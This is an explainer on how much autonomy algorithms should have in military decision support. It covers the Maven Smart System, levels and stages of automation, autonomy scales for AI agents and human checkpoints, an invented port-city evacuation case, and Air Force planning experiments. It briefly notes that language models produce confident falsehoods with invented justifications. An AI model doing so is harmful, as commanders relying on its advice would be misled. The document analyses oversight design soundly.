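# How much autonomy algorithms should have in military decision support and analysis

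## What military decision support is and why delegation is in question

Military decision support is the use of software to help commanders and their staffs make sense of information, prepare plans and choose between them. Such software dates from the 1970s. For most of the time since, it used hand-written rules to do narrow tasks, such as calculating how far an aircraft could fly on its fuel. Newer systems search drone video for vehicles, summarise intelligence reports, and draft and rank plans. A person still formally decides, but by then software may have selected the facts, framed the options and ranked one first. No one has yet settled how much of that work an algorithm should do without a person, or how to determine this.

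### The work of a staff

No commander of a large force can read every report, so a staff of officers does most of the reading and much of the thinking. Under the U.S. Army's *ADP 5-0* (2012), a doctrine manual, the commander drives operations, and the staff helps the commander understand situations and make and carry out decisions. In the Army's standard planning method, described in a handbook from the Center for Army Lessons Learned, staff officers seek out information in their own fields, such as logistics or intelligence. They assess how it affects each course of action (one of several plans the staff offers the commander) and base their recommendations on that assessment. According to the handbook, mistakes from the early steps cause more and more trouble as planning goes on, which matters for software because it does the most in those steps.

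A decision-support system is software that analyses information, drafts options or recommends a choice, while a person formally decides. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes its role using the observe-orient-decide-act cycle, a model of decision-making that the US colonel John Boyd introduced. In this model, a fighter pilot or a headquarters observes what is happening, orients by working out what it means, decides, acts, and then observes again. Software contributes mainly to observing and orienting, by turning raw intelligence into a coherent picture. It can also generate, evaluate and rank courses of action, which extends its role into the decision itself.

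A decision-support system differs from an autonomous weapon. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) uses the International Committee of the Red Cross's definition of an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. A decision-support system shapes a choice that a person then makes. Scientific American drew this distinction in describing Claude, a language model used at the US defence department, which summarised information but could not fire a weapon.

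The distinction is sound but less reassuring than it seems, because if a tired staff passes on a recommendation without examining it, the software has in effect made the decision. Nadibaidze and colleagues are wary of the word "support" because it presumes that the software strengthens the human role in a decision, and they find many cases where the software appears to weaken it. They also think that the long international debate about autonomous weapons has drawn attention away from advisory systems, which may prove more influential.

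### Kinds of software and kinds of error

Automation means giving a task, or part of one, to a machine. Autonomy is how much of a task a system carries out without a person directing or approving it. A program that works out an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed automates a calculation, but it runs only when an officer asks. A program that watches a video feed all night and decides when to alert an analyst has much more autonomy.

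In machine learning, developers give a program many examples instead of writing its rules, and the program adjusts its internal parameters until it can reproduce the patterns in those examples. Such a program can handle material, like photographs, for which nobody could write adequate rules, but even its developers often cannot trace how it got from an input to an output. A large language model is a machine-learning system that learns from vast amounts of text and produces text, such as a briefing or a draft plan, in response to instructions.

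An AI agent is software, usually built around a language model, that pursues a goal through a series of steps and uses tools such as databases. Cameron Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told Congress in *Written Statement for the Record* that GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general AI platform, had more than 60,000 agents. That count is a poor measure of daily use. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that one official could not build agents on the platform or connect it to an inbox, and spent four hours on government systems doing what took 20 minutes at home.

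Many military tools are detectors, which sort cases into those that match what the user is looking for and those that do not. A false positive is a case the detector flags by mistake, and a false negative is a real case it misses. Sensitivity is the share of real cases the detector flags, and specificity is the share of all other cases it does not flag. The base rate is the share of the population searched that consists of real cases.

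Suppose a detector searches satellite images of 10,000 vehicles for missile launchers, and 100 of the vehicles are launchers, a base rate of 1 per cent. The detector correctly flags 90 per cent of the launchers (its sensitivity) and correctly rules out 95 per cent of the other vehicles (its specificity).

| | Launchers (100) | Other vehicles (9,900) |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 90 true positives | 495 false positives |
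| No alarm | 10 false negatives | 9,405 true negatives |

The detector raises 585 alarms, of which only 90, about 15 per cent, point to a launcher. If half of the vehicles were launchers, about 95 per cent of the same detector's alarms would be right. So a headquarters that knows a detector's sensitivity and specificity also needs a rough idea of how rare the target is before it can judge how far to trust an alarm.

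### The Maven Smart System

The best-documented decision-support system now in use is the US military's Maven Smart System. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 to sift drone video with algorithms. Analysts at the time often spent sixteen-hour days watching the footage. Google withdrew from the project in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir, a data-integration company, took over as the main industrial partner.

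*What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the think tank CSIS, describes how the system is used in targeting. Maven gathers satellite images, drone video, radar, intercepted signals and documents onto one map. In 2024, US Central Command, which covers the Middle East, was feeding it data from 179 sources. Computer-vision models search the imagery and draw a yellow box around each possible target, and human analysts remain responsible for checking the labels. A user can then select a target, and an algorithm proposes and ranks the aircraft or other assets that could strike it. On the same screen, the user compares these options by time to strike, distance and fuel, orders the strike and watches the result.

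Language models let staffs use the system for ordinary staff work too. Users can ask questions about their own documents and set up assistants for particular jobs. Sean Batir, a former Maven technology chief at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, has said that the models can help analysts interpret an adversary's intent and develop courses of action. It is harder to establish how often staffs rely on them for that, because much of CSIS's account of these uses comes from Palantir's documents and demonstrations.

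Anthropic's Claude did this work until the company and the Pentagon fell out over contract terms that barred its use for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. In September 2026 Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters that Maven had moved to other models months before. Michael said users preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT and found xAI's Grok faster, as Vincent reported. Palantir's technology chief said the replacement had no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*). That may be true of speed and availability, but each model fails in its own ways, as Scientific American pointed out. Staff who had learned when to doubt Claude have to learn this again for its successors.

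Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, according to a senior Pentagon official quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) reports that all the US combatant commands, the headquarters that run operations by region or function, now use it. Some NATO allies use it too. Every Marine Corps command has had access since October 2026, and *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) puts the system's intake at about 6 million pages of text a day. The Army's basic Maven course for operators takes six hours and its overview for senior leaders takes two, as the Army's Mission Command Center of Excellence (2026) reports in *MCCoE Maven Smart System training prepares 166th RSG for upcoming missions*.

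According to the same Army account, Maven is displacing older systems such as the Command Post Computing Environment, which ran on stacks of servers and displayed fixed positions of friendly and enemy forces. Maven needs only a user licence and flags targets from live feeds. US European Command has built a tool on Maven to replace its common operations picture, the shared map of a theatre. The Marines have replaced their manual process for situation reports with a Maven application. In a March 2026 presentation quoted by CSIS, Stanley said that for targeting, Maven replaced about eight or nine systems, and that people used to move detections between them by hand.

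The replacement is far from complete. Pentagon budget papers still describe the present state as "fragmented deployments" and ask for more than $1.5 billion to widen access, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD wants more than $2B in fiscal 2027* (2026). In August, people familiar with the programme told DefenseScoop that the department had disclosed very little to show progress beyond that state (*Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director*, 2026).

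An often-repeated claim about Maven is that about 20 people using it matched a targeting cell of about 2,000 from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The claim comes from Emelia Probasco's *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Probasco's team interviewed current and former members of the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, Pentagon officials and contractors, and watched one development exercise in June 2023. The 20 people worked in the corps's Scarlet Dragon exercises, which range from simulations to live fire at practice targets, while the 2,000 worked in a war. Probasco gives no error rate for either group. The comparison is decent evidence that software can save a great deal of labour in moving information, but weak evidence that 20 people check targets as well as 2,000 did.

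Probasco also reports that Army leaders next hoped to have firing units choose or dismiss a thousand targets in an hour. If a cell of 20 people divided these decisions evenly, each person would have 72 seconds per decision.

### The case for delegation and the case for caution

The first argument for delegation is the volume of data. In 2022 the technology chief of the satellite company Maxar told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its imagery. During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan some drones filmed around the clock and nobody watched the footage, so the realistic alternative to review by an algorithm was often no review. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who founded Project Maven, recalls that staffs spent 97 per cent of their time assembling data and 3 per cent analysing it. The second argument is speed, since a correct answer is useless once the target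 has moved or the road has closed. Stanley told Congress that, during the 2026 campaign against Iran, Maven and a companion data platform cut the time needed to coordinate targeting from weeks to hours. Elsewhere in the same testimony, Stanley described targeting timelines shrinking from days to seconds, so the size of the gain is uncertain even if targeting did get faster. The third argument is that people are scarce. If one officer with software can do what used to take several, a small headquarters can attempt work that previously required a large one.

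The case for caution rests partly on the difficulty of predicting human behaviour. Images of vehicles are plentiful, and an analyst can check a label against the picture, but there is no comparable data or check for predictions of what an enemy commander will do next or how a crowd will take an order. According to another CSET study, accurate models of such behaviour do not exist, data about war are scarce and often skewed by deception or sensor placement, and some uncertainty would remain however much data a force collected. The study also reports that AI systems tend to fail in settings unlike their training data, which is a serious weakness in war. Language models can produce confident falsehoods and invented justifications for them. People under stress may then rely on the advice more than its accuracy warrants, a tendency known as automation bias. Organisations make a similar mistake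 when they give a decision too few resources because they overrate the software. These risks complicate the staffing argument, because the officers whom the software replaces might have noticed its mistakes.

Both cases can be right about different tasks. Wood and colleagues argue that objections to one type of system do not always apply to another, and that people should debate specific systems in specific uses. An image detector and a forecast of public anger may appear on the same screen but deserve very different amounts of trust.

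### An invented example: the port city

In an invented case, a headquarters must evacuate civilians from a port city as fighting approaches. It can take them out by sea now, on ships already in the harbour, or by air in two days, when transport aircraft arrive. Leaving by sea would send large crowds through narrow streets to the docks, but waiting for the aircraft would keep the civilians close to the fighting for longer.

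The headquarters has four tools. A population model simulates how many residents would obey an order to leave and which roads they would take. A sentiment feed uses social media posts to estimate whether people in the city trust the force. A disinformation detector flags posts that look like part of a hostile campaign, and an unrest warning tool estimates the chance of rioting over the next few days. None of these tools applies force, and the commander signs the order whatever the decision is.

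Suppose residents start posting, correctly, that the docks are unsafe. The detector flags their posts as hostile. The sentiment feed leaves out flagged posts, so it makes the city look calmer than it is. The warning tool uses the feed as one of its inputs and lowers its estimate of unrest. A language model then drafts a recommendation to sail at once. The commander finds the draft reasonable and approves it without having seen the posts.

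## Levels and stages of automation

Saying that the commander in the port city decided with software support leaves out most of what happened. Engineers have tried since the 1970s to describe such arrangements more precisely, and many of the scales now used for AI agents derive from a list of ten levels of automation that two engineers wrote for undersea robots.

### The ten levels

*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) examines how a computer can help a person operate the arms and sensors of a remote undersea vehicle, in tasks such as searching for and recovering objects. Its scale of automation runs from a computer that gives no help to one that ignores the operator. The table paraphrases later authors' condensed wording of the scale.

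| Level | What the computer does | Shortened scale |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the person makes every decision and takes every action | Manual |
| 2 | Lays out the full set of options | Propose |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Propose |
| 4 | Recommends one option | Propose |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if the person approves | Approve |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts | Veto |
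| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | Report |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request | Independent |
| 9 | Acts, and determines for itself whether to inform the person | Independent |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person | Independent |

The right-hand column is this reference's own unofficial grouping, with breaks where the person's position changes. For example, if the officer on duty leaves the desk, the action stops under "approve" but goes ahead under "veto". The officer is assured of finding out about the action under "report" but not under "independent".

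The grouping hides an important difference between systems that give advice. Level 2 and level 4 systems both only propose, but an officer who sees every route out of a city (level 2) may notice that one is missing or that the ranking looks odd. An officer who sees a single recommendation (level 4) has much less information to judge it by. The original level number is the better label when this difference matters.

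### The four stages

The ten levels describe choosing and acting, and cover little of the work that comes before a choice. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) includes that work by dividing a task into four classes of function: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying the action out. A system can automate each function to a different level, from fully manual to fully automatic. For example, a hospital system could diagnose a patient entirely by itself and leave the treatment entirely to a physician.

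Applying the levels to the first two stages takes some translation, since a program that filters posts does not "act" in the usual sense. A workable reading is that the program's action is to include or drop a piece of information, or to reach an estimate. On that reading the sentiment feed from the port city has this profile:

| Stage | What happens | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering | The feed collects posts and drops those that the disinformation detector flagged, with no notice to the analyst | Independent (8) |
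| Analysing | The feed turns the remaining posts into an estimate of trust and displays it | Report (7) |
| Choosing | The staff and commander pick a plan; the feed suggests none | Manual (1) |
| Acting | Troops and ships' crews carry out the order | Manual (1) |

The feed had the most autonomy at the gathering stage, where it dropped the residents' correct warnings about the docks and nobody was checking. An inspector who asked only about the decision would miss this and rate the feed as manual. The designer could lower the gathering stage to the report level by displaying the number of dropped posts beside a sample of them, or to the veto level by holding dropped posts for an hour so that an analyst could restore some. Either change would have given the staff a chance to learn what residents were saying, without affecting the commander's authority.

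Such a profile often cannot be reduced to one overall figure. The feed filters independently but recommends nothing, while a planning tool might let analysts choose every input and then recommend a plan. There is no common unit for comparing how much autonomy the two have.

### Choosing a stage and a level

Parasuraman and colleagues meant their model as a design procedure as well as a description. The designer first chooses which stages to automate and a provisional level for each, then tests what this does to the people involved. The tests cover four things:

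- mental workload
- situation awareness, meaning a person's grasp of what is going on
- complacency, meaning lax checking of a system that usually works
- loss of skill

The designer considers secondary criteria, such as the reliability of the automation and the consequences of wrong decisions, only after that step. If the design fails at either step, the designer changes the stage or level of automation and tests again.

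Reliability comes second because automation changes the work left to people and can add new coordination tasks. An accurate tool can therefore still make a staff worse at its job.

Suppose the designer of the port city's unrest warning tool sets its analysis at the "report" level, with a new estimate on the screen every hour. To test workload, the designer could time analysts with and without the tool, including the minutes they spend checking it. To test situation awareness, an instructor could blank the screen during an exercise and ask where crowds are gathering and why. To test complacency, on which experimental results are mixed, the instructor could plant a false estimate and count who objects. Skill loss takes longer to show, so the analysts would have to produce a forecast by hand after some months of use. The designer would then compare the tool's past warnings with what happened,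 and weigh the harm of a missed riot against that of a needless alarm. If the analysts had stopped catching planted errors, the designer could lower the level to "propose", where the tool would display several readings of the evidence and leave the estimate to the analysts.

Developers of analysis software often skip the first step. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) reviewed 37 user studies of AI help with making sense of data. Many of the systems ran the whole analysis and left the user to accept or reject the result, which confined those studies to levels 4 and 5. None of those studies investigated what help the users wanted. Much of the evidence therefore comes from systems that give a person a finished product to judge, and it provides little information about designs that automate one step and leave the next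 to an analyst.

The procedure lists what to measure but sets no threshold, so two headquarters with identical test results could reasonably choose different levels of automation.

### Objections to levels

Sheridan remarked in 2000 that people had taken the scale's level descriptions more seriously than expected. In 2012 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, called levels of autonomy attractive but unproductive as a scientific basis for planning development. Shneiderman (2020) quotes both criticisms in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* and adds that, because more automation on a single scale always means less human control, designers come to think they must give up one to get the other.

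Shneiderman plots automation and human control on separate axes. An airbag has high automation and almost no human control, because nobody could react in time, while piano playing is the reverse. A land mine has little of either. For complex and poorly understood tasks, Shneiderman recommends high levels of both. The port city's population model could be built that way. It might simulate thousands of evacuations while letting the planner close a street, change the share of residents who obey the order, and rerun the simulation.

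The four stages already allow for part of this, since a system can automate analysis and leave the choice to a person. Shneiderman grants that the stages refine the levels but thinks they still imply that full automation is the goal. That criticism seems unfair, because the procedure for choosing a level can send the designer back to a lower one. The trade-off between automation and human control is also real at the moment of acting, because software either waits for a person or acts without one.

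The second axis also needs its own measure, or any headquarters could claim high human control just because a person signs off. In the case of the Boeing 737 MAX, which Shneiderman discusses, the designers believed that an automated flight-control system could not fail. They left it out of the user manual and did not train pilots to switch to manual override. Without that knowledge, the pilots could do little to exercise the control they nominally had.

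Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw and colleagues, who study joint work between people and robots, criticize levels for dividing a task into a human share and a machine share while ignoring how each depends on the other. An officer choosing an evacuation route needs to know which roads the model treated as open, and the model can't account for a closed bridge unless somebody enters the closure. On this view, a designer should work out what the person and the machine must each be able to observe, predict and direct in the other. Shneiderman, who also dislikes levels, rejects the idea of computers as teammates, but a designer can meet this requirement without treating the computer as one.

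The port city example supports this objection. A reviewer could have found each tool's profile tolerable on its own, but the harm came from an error passing from one tool to the next. The framework can account for this if the profile also records what each stage passes on and who can see and correct it, but it then loses much of the simplicity that made it popular.

The stages also suggest an order that real work does not follow. Ziadeh and Knoche describe data analysis as a loop, in which an analyst starts from a hypothesis, decides what to examine, interprets the findings and forms a new hypothesis. An analyst therefore makes choices before gathering data as well as after. Somebody on the port city's staff had to think of leaving by sea before anyone collected data on the docks. The problem is smaller if the four stages are treated as kinds of work that recur rather than as steps in a fixed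 order. A staff can then set one level of automation for choosing what to search for and another for choosing a plan.

### Whether levels predict anything

The most damaging criticism is that the scheme may predict people's performance poorly. Its defenders expect more automation, whether through a higher level or a later stage, to improve performance in routine work but worsen it when the automation fails. They call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. A pooled analysis of 18 experiments supported it.

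Jamieson and Skraaning pointed out in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (2018) that only four of the 18 experiments used anyone other than students. Among those four, more automation improved routine performance for airline pilots, worsened it for military personnel working outside their own expertise, and made no difference in the other two. Jamieson and Skraaning also collected reports from industry. Several airlines had written policies around fixed levels and then abandoned them, because pilots combine autopilot, autothrottle and other functions in ways that don't form a sequence of levels. At a 2014 workshop on automated drilling, a speaker asked whether anyone found the levels useful, and nobody said yes.

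Jamieson and Skraaning then tested expert operators in a full nuclear power plant simulator and did not find the predicted trade-off (*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, 2019). Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the fault was in a plant valve, while the software that guided operators through their procedures kept working. This objection matters for a military headquarters, whose main worry is software that gives wrong advice. But Wickens and colleagues also concede that their own evidence did not include professionals in complex settings and that the effect's relevance to real work remains open. Jamieson and Skraaning kept their sceptical conclusion in a rejoinder, *The Harder They Fall?* (2020).

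Wickens had already defended the framework against David Kaber, an engineer who wanted to keep levels of automation but found the experiments inconsistent and the models too coarse. *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* (Wickens, 2017) argued that both simpler and more elaborate versions of the model could meet some of Kaber's concerns about its use in design. Slides on a NASA site present a simpler version that merges the four stages into two, working out what is going on and deciding what to do. The slides also recommend making the automation transparent to reduce the effects of failure.

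The stages and levels of automation are a good way to identify which parts of the work software does. They are weak predictors of how officers will perform at a given level, so a headquarters that wants to know this will have to test its own officers.

### Scales for AI agents

Language-model agents have prompted new scales, most of which still arrange autonomy in a single series of levels. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the user's role. An operator directs the work and calls on the agent for help. A collaborator shares planning and tasks with the agent. A consultant gives feedback while the agent leads, an approver steps in only when the stakes are high, and an observer watches and can shut the agent down.

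Feng and colleagues illustrate these roles with a single request, for a report on the economic impact of generative AI. When the user is an operator, the agent suggests search terms and summarises what the user opens. When the user is a consultant, the agent plans and does the research itself, and the user can comment but may be unable to take over. The model and its tools are the same in both cases. They conclude that an agent's autonomy is a design decision that developers can make separately from its capability.

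The same label can mean different things on different scales. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reproduces a scale by Morris and colleagues in which the "consultant" is the AI, which contributes only when a person invokes it. In Feng and colleagues' scale, the consultant is the human, and the agent runs the job. A military contract that asked for a "consultant" system could therefore get either kind of system.

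*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure for the oil company ExxonMobil that separates what an agent can do from what it is allowed to do. Reviewers first rate the agent's capability, which sets the highest level of autonomy they may permit. They then choose a level and lower it if the risk is unacceptable. If even the lowest level is too risky, the developers must redesign the application. At the middle level, the agent acts under supervision, and its actions must be approved, reversible or subject to some other safeguard. Saving changes to a code repository counts as reversible, but sending control commands to a chemical process does not.

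*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) points out that whether an action can be reversed depends on the action itself, regardless of who authorised it. An agent's edits to a draft evacuation plan are easy to reverse, but a message that sends thousands of residents to the docks is hard to reverse even if the commander approved it. This favours setting a level of automation for each class of action rather than for the agent as a whole. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) takes the same approach to software security. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets levels for classes of task, weighing expected harm against the cost of review.

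There are also too many agents on GenAI.mil for any staff to approve every step they take. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accepts that people cannot approve each action in a long chain, and recommends human decisions at defined points according to risk, reversibility and sensitivity. Developers can relax these requirements as an agent proves reliable. But a military agent will build most of its record in exercises and routine work, which may be a poor guide to how it will perform in the first week of a war.

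For military advice, these scales are least detailed where detail is most needed. Zheng and colleagues put all decision support at the second level, whether the software finds a document or recommends a plan. They note that bad advice can degrade human decisions, but their scale doesn't distinguish advice that is easy to check from advice that isn't. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* adapts the 2000 model but keeps only the stages of choosing and acting, so it doesn't cover the port city's sentiment feed, which did neither.

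*Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026), a proposal from the US National Defense University written in a personal capacity, also uses five levels, but the first two both concern advice. Assistive AI gathers data, finds patterns and makes recommendations. Advisory AI ranks options and shapes courses of action, and Annett and Giordano warn that at this level the software begins to frame the problem before anyone deliberates. The remaining levels run from supervised execution of limited tasks to self-directed action in complex environments. For each level, the paper sets out the human role, the main risk and the engagement required, which at the advisory level means that officers must question the system's assumptions and logic.

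Annett and Giordano would build this into a command model called SYNTHComm, with mandatory human checkpoints at set thresholds, transparent outputs and auditable logs. For each mission, commanders would require more human involvement when risk is high and allow more autonomy when time is short. Many military decisions are both risky and urgent, and Annett and Giordano do not say which rule should apply in those cases. They also say that early intelligence systems have already narrowed the options people consider, but give no data. Their table is a reasonable list of concerns at each level, but it still needs the kind of testing that Parasuraman and colleagues asked for.

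A single scale of autonomy is least adequate when one agent performs all four stages. Suppose the port city's headquarters replaces its separate tools with an agent and asks for an evacuation plan. The agent searches for posts, discards those it rates as hostile, estimates the risk of unrest, chooses the sea route, drafts the orders and waits for approval before sending them. Feng and colleagues would class the commander as an approver, which can suggest more control than the commander has. The agent gathers and analyses information independently, proposes a single plan and needs approval only to act. It may also return to earlier stages with its search already narrowed. If an early search makes the sea route look promising, the agent may then look mainly for information about ships.

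When the tools were separate, an analyst could have checked what passed from one to the next. With the agent, designers have to create those handovers. They could require it to submit its sources, including the posts it discarded, before it estimates anything, and to present at least two plans before it drafts orders. They could also let it search freely but give it no means of sending messages. Each stop reduces the time the agent saves, so designers should put stops where a mistake would be hard to see later or impossible to undo.

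## Which steps of a decision an algorithm can take

The four stages of automation treat choosing as a single stage, but choosing a way out of the port city takes several steps. Somebody has to list the routes, work out how each could go, estimate how likely each outcome is and judge how good or bad it would be. Software may do some of these steps well and others badly, so it helps to separate them before deciding which to hand over.

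### The four-step proposal

DeWees, Umphres and Tung (2021), in *Machine Learning and Life-and-Death Decisions on the Battlefield*, think it is a mistake to ask whether people or algorithms should make life-and-death choices. All three were serving US Air Force officers, two of them with doctorates in decision science. They break any choice into four steps:

1. List the alternatives.
2. Define the possible results of each alternative.
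3. Estimate how probable each result is, given the alternative.
4. Decide how much each result is worth.

In their example, a fighter pilot hunting a surface-to-air missile system can attack from long range, which is safer, or from close in, which is more likely to succeed. Either attack can end in four ways, because the pilot may or may not destroy the missile system and may or may not survive, so the pilot needs eight probabilities. The pilot then has to weigh the missile system against the lives of the pilot, the enemy and any bystanders on a single scale, called utility.

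The rest is arithmetic. The expected utility of an alternative *a* is

EU(*a*) = Σ p(*o* | *a*) × u(*o*)

where *o* runs over the possible results, p(*o* | *a*) is the probability of a result if the commander chooses *a*, and u(*o*) is what that result is worth. The rational choice is the alternative with the highest total. "Rational" here means only that the choice fits the stated values, which may themselves be bad ones.

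DeWees and colleagues want algorithms to take the lead in listing alternatives and results and estimating probabilities, with occasional human input, while people alone set values. They think real combat offers too many combinations for a person to list, and that people estimate probabilities badly because they go by how easily examples come to mind and struggle to combine even two conditional probabilities. They leave values to people because setting them is an ethical judgement as well as a prediction of what will help win, and commanders can be torn over it even when they know exactly what will happen. They argue that a commander who sets the values stays responsible for the decision while software does the rest quickly.

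For an algorithm to compare attacks, the commander has to state values as numbers. Suppose that destroying an enemy aircraft carrier adds 1,000 points and losing a fighter jet subtracts 500. An attack that destroys one carrier without losses scores 1,000, and so does one that destroys two carriers but loses two fighters (2,000 − 1,000). A commander who strongly prefers one of these attacks has stated the wrong numbers and should change them.

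In the example, every fighter has the same value. But a commander with forty fighters might trade two of them for a second carrier, while a commander with only two left might refuse, and no fixed value per fighter fits both. Expected utility can represent both preferences if the commander assigns values to whole outcomes instead of single aircraft, but the commander must then supply many more numbers.

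### The port city as a calculation

Suppose the headquarters in the port city has estimates for both of its plans. Leaving by sea has a 70 per cent chance of going smoothly and a 30 per cent chance of a violent clash at the docks. Leaving by air has a 90 per cent chance of going smoothly and a 10 per cent chance of a clash. The commander values a smooth evacuation by sea at 100 but one by air at only 60, because residents would spend two more days near the fighting. The commander has not yet said how bad a clash would be, so call its value −*c*.

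EU(sea) = 0.7 × 100 − 0.3*c* = 70 − 0.3*c*

EU(air) = 0.9 × 60 − 0.1*c* = 54 − 0.1*c*

The scores for sea, 70 − 0.3*c*, and air, 54 − 0.1*c*, are equal when *c* is 80. Sea scores higher below that and air scores higher above it, so a commander who puts *c* at 50 should go by sea.

Suppose a third plan, which nobody listed, was to negotiate a corridor with the opposing force and let civilians leave by road. This plan had a 95 per cent chance of going smoothly, an outcome worth 80, and a 5 per cent chance of a clash.

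| Plan | Smooth | Clash | Expected utility | At *c* = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sea | 70% (worth 100) | 30% | 70 − 0.3*c* | 55 |
| Air | 90% (worth 60) | 10% | 54 − 0.1*c* | 49 |
| Corridor (unlisted) | 95% (worth 80) | 5% | 76 − 0.05*c* | 73.5 |

The corridor beats both listed plans at *c* = 50 and at every other value of *c* from zero up. But the calculation compared only the listed plans, so it could not have selected the corridor, however carefully the commander thought about the harm of a clash. The list excluded the best plan even though the commander had sole control of the values, as the proposal requires.

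Small errors in the probabilities can also change the recommendation. At *c* = 50, sea loses its lead over air if the chance of a clash at the docks is 34 per cent instead of 30. The disinformation detector could easily have caused an error of four percentage points when it dropped the residents' correct warnings about the docks, and the commander would have seen only a recommendation to sail.

### Machine-drafted options

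Software already drafts courses of action for US forces. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), a benchmark of legal and moral risk in language models' military decisions, lists several such programmes, including Thunderforge, a planning platform that the US commands for Europe and the Indo-Pacific have piloted. The US Air Force's 2025 DASH experiments (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming) provide some of the most direct public evidence on how machine drafts compare with human ones.

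DASH-2 tested software on a narrow task, matching available weapons to known targets. Six companies and one Air Force team watched battle managers work without software, then had two weeks to build tools. According to Henley's official account, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, the tools answered in under ten seconds, produced 30 times as many options as people working alone, and were about as accurate.

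Major General Robert Claude, who worked on the programme, was more guarded. Claude told reporters that people had produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes and software had produced ten in about eight seconds, but that not all of the software's plans would work. The faults were subtle, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) points out that subtle errors take more expertise to correct than blatant ones.

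The two accounts are compatible, since people's plans contain errors too. But the number of options makes them slow to check. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. Henley mentions one tool whose recommendations were valid 70 per cent of the time, though a single adjustment would have raised that to more than 90 per cent. At 70 per cent, 90 of 300 options would be faulty, and an officer who checked one option a minute would need five hours to check all 300.

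DASH-3, held in September 2025, covered broader problems. Besides planning airstrikes, participants had to reroute aircraft whose base was damaged, protect a drifting Navy ship and investigate an odd electromagnetic signal. Seven teams again supplied tools, and operators came from the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom. People took about 19 minutes to produce courses of action, and 48 per cent of their options were "viable and tactically valid". The tools took less than a minute, and 97 per cent of the best tool's options met the same standard, according to Henley in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*.

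The comparison probably exaggerates the software's advantage, because it sets the best of seven tools against people as a group, and Henley gives no scores for the other six. The conditions also favoured software, as the programme's director, Colonel John Ohlund, explained in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*. The organisers deliberately put the operators under stress and gave them problems outside their normal training. One junior participant had no experience with electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of documents beforehand, and people forgot parts of them while the best tools retained everything. The company behind the winning tool had also cleaned up the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance for its software in advance, which a headquarters in a fast-moving war might not have time to do.

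Henley does not define "viable" or "tactically valid". In context, the terms seem to mean that a force could carry out the plan and that the plan made tactical sense, given things like fuel, timing and routes. A tool that passes this test would be useful to an officer who has to produce a plan in a minute. But DASH-3 was a weak test of whether the tools had overcome the kind of error that the general described, because the organisers introduced weather by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed. A viability score also cannot show whether a plan is worth carrying out or whether a better one is missing. In the port city, both sea and air are viable, so a tool that listed only those two would score 100 per cent.

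Ohlund said no tool was ready for operational use. Generating courses of action is also one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model for reaching an executable plan. The operators seem to have understood these limits. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who began as a sceptic, called some outputs "about 80% solutions" and a good foundation to build on.

The list depends largely on an earlier step, when a staff works out what its mission requires. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (2026) distinguishes tasks stated in a higher headquarters' order, which software can extract from the text, from implied tasks, which the commander identifies by judgement. An order to seize a town, for instance, may imply securing the road to it. The paper calls for more precision in this phase than in any other because errors there are likely to produce flawed plans. In the port city,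 the order is to evacuate civilians, and it doesn't mention negotiating. The corridor will reach the list only if somebody reads the order as permission to talk to the enemy.

DASH therefore supports part of the claim that machines should list the alternatives. Software can generate workable combinations of aircraft, weapons and routes faster than people can, and perhaps better. There is much less evidence that it can identify when a different kind of plan is needed.

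### Language models in simulated crises

DeWees and colleagues reserve valuing for people mainly on moral grounds, but it also matters in practice what software does when nobody gives it any values. An expected-utility program cannot rank sea against air until somebody enters *c*, but a language model will recommend a route anyway. The weight it gives to a clash comes from its training texts, its developers' later adjustments and the wording of the request. Researchers have studied these hidden weights by having models make decisions for states in imaginary crises.

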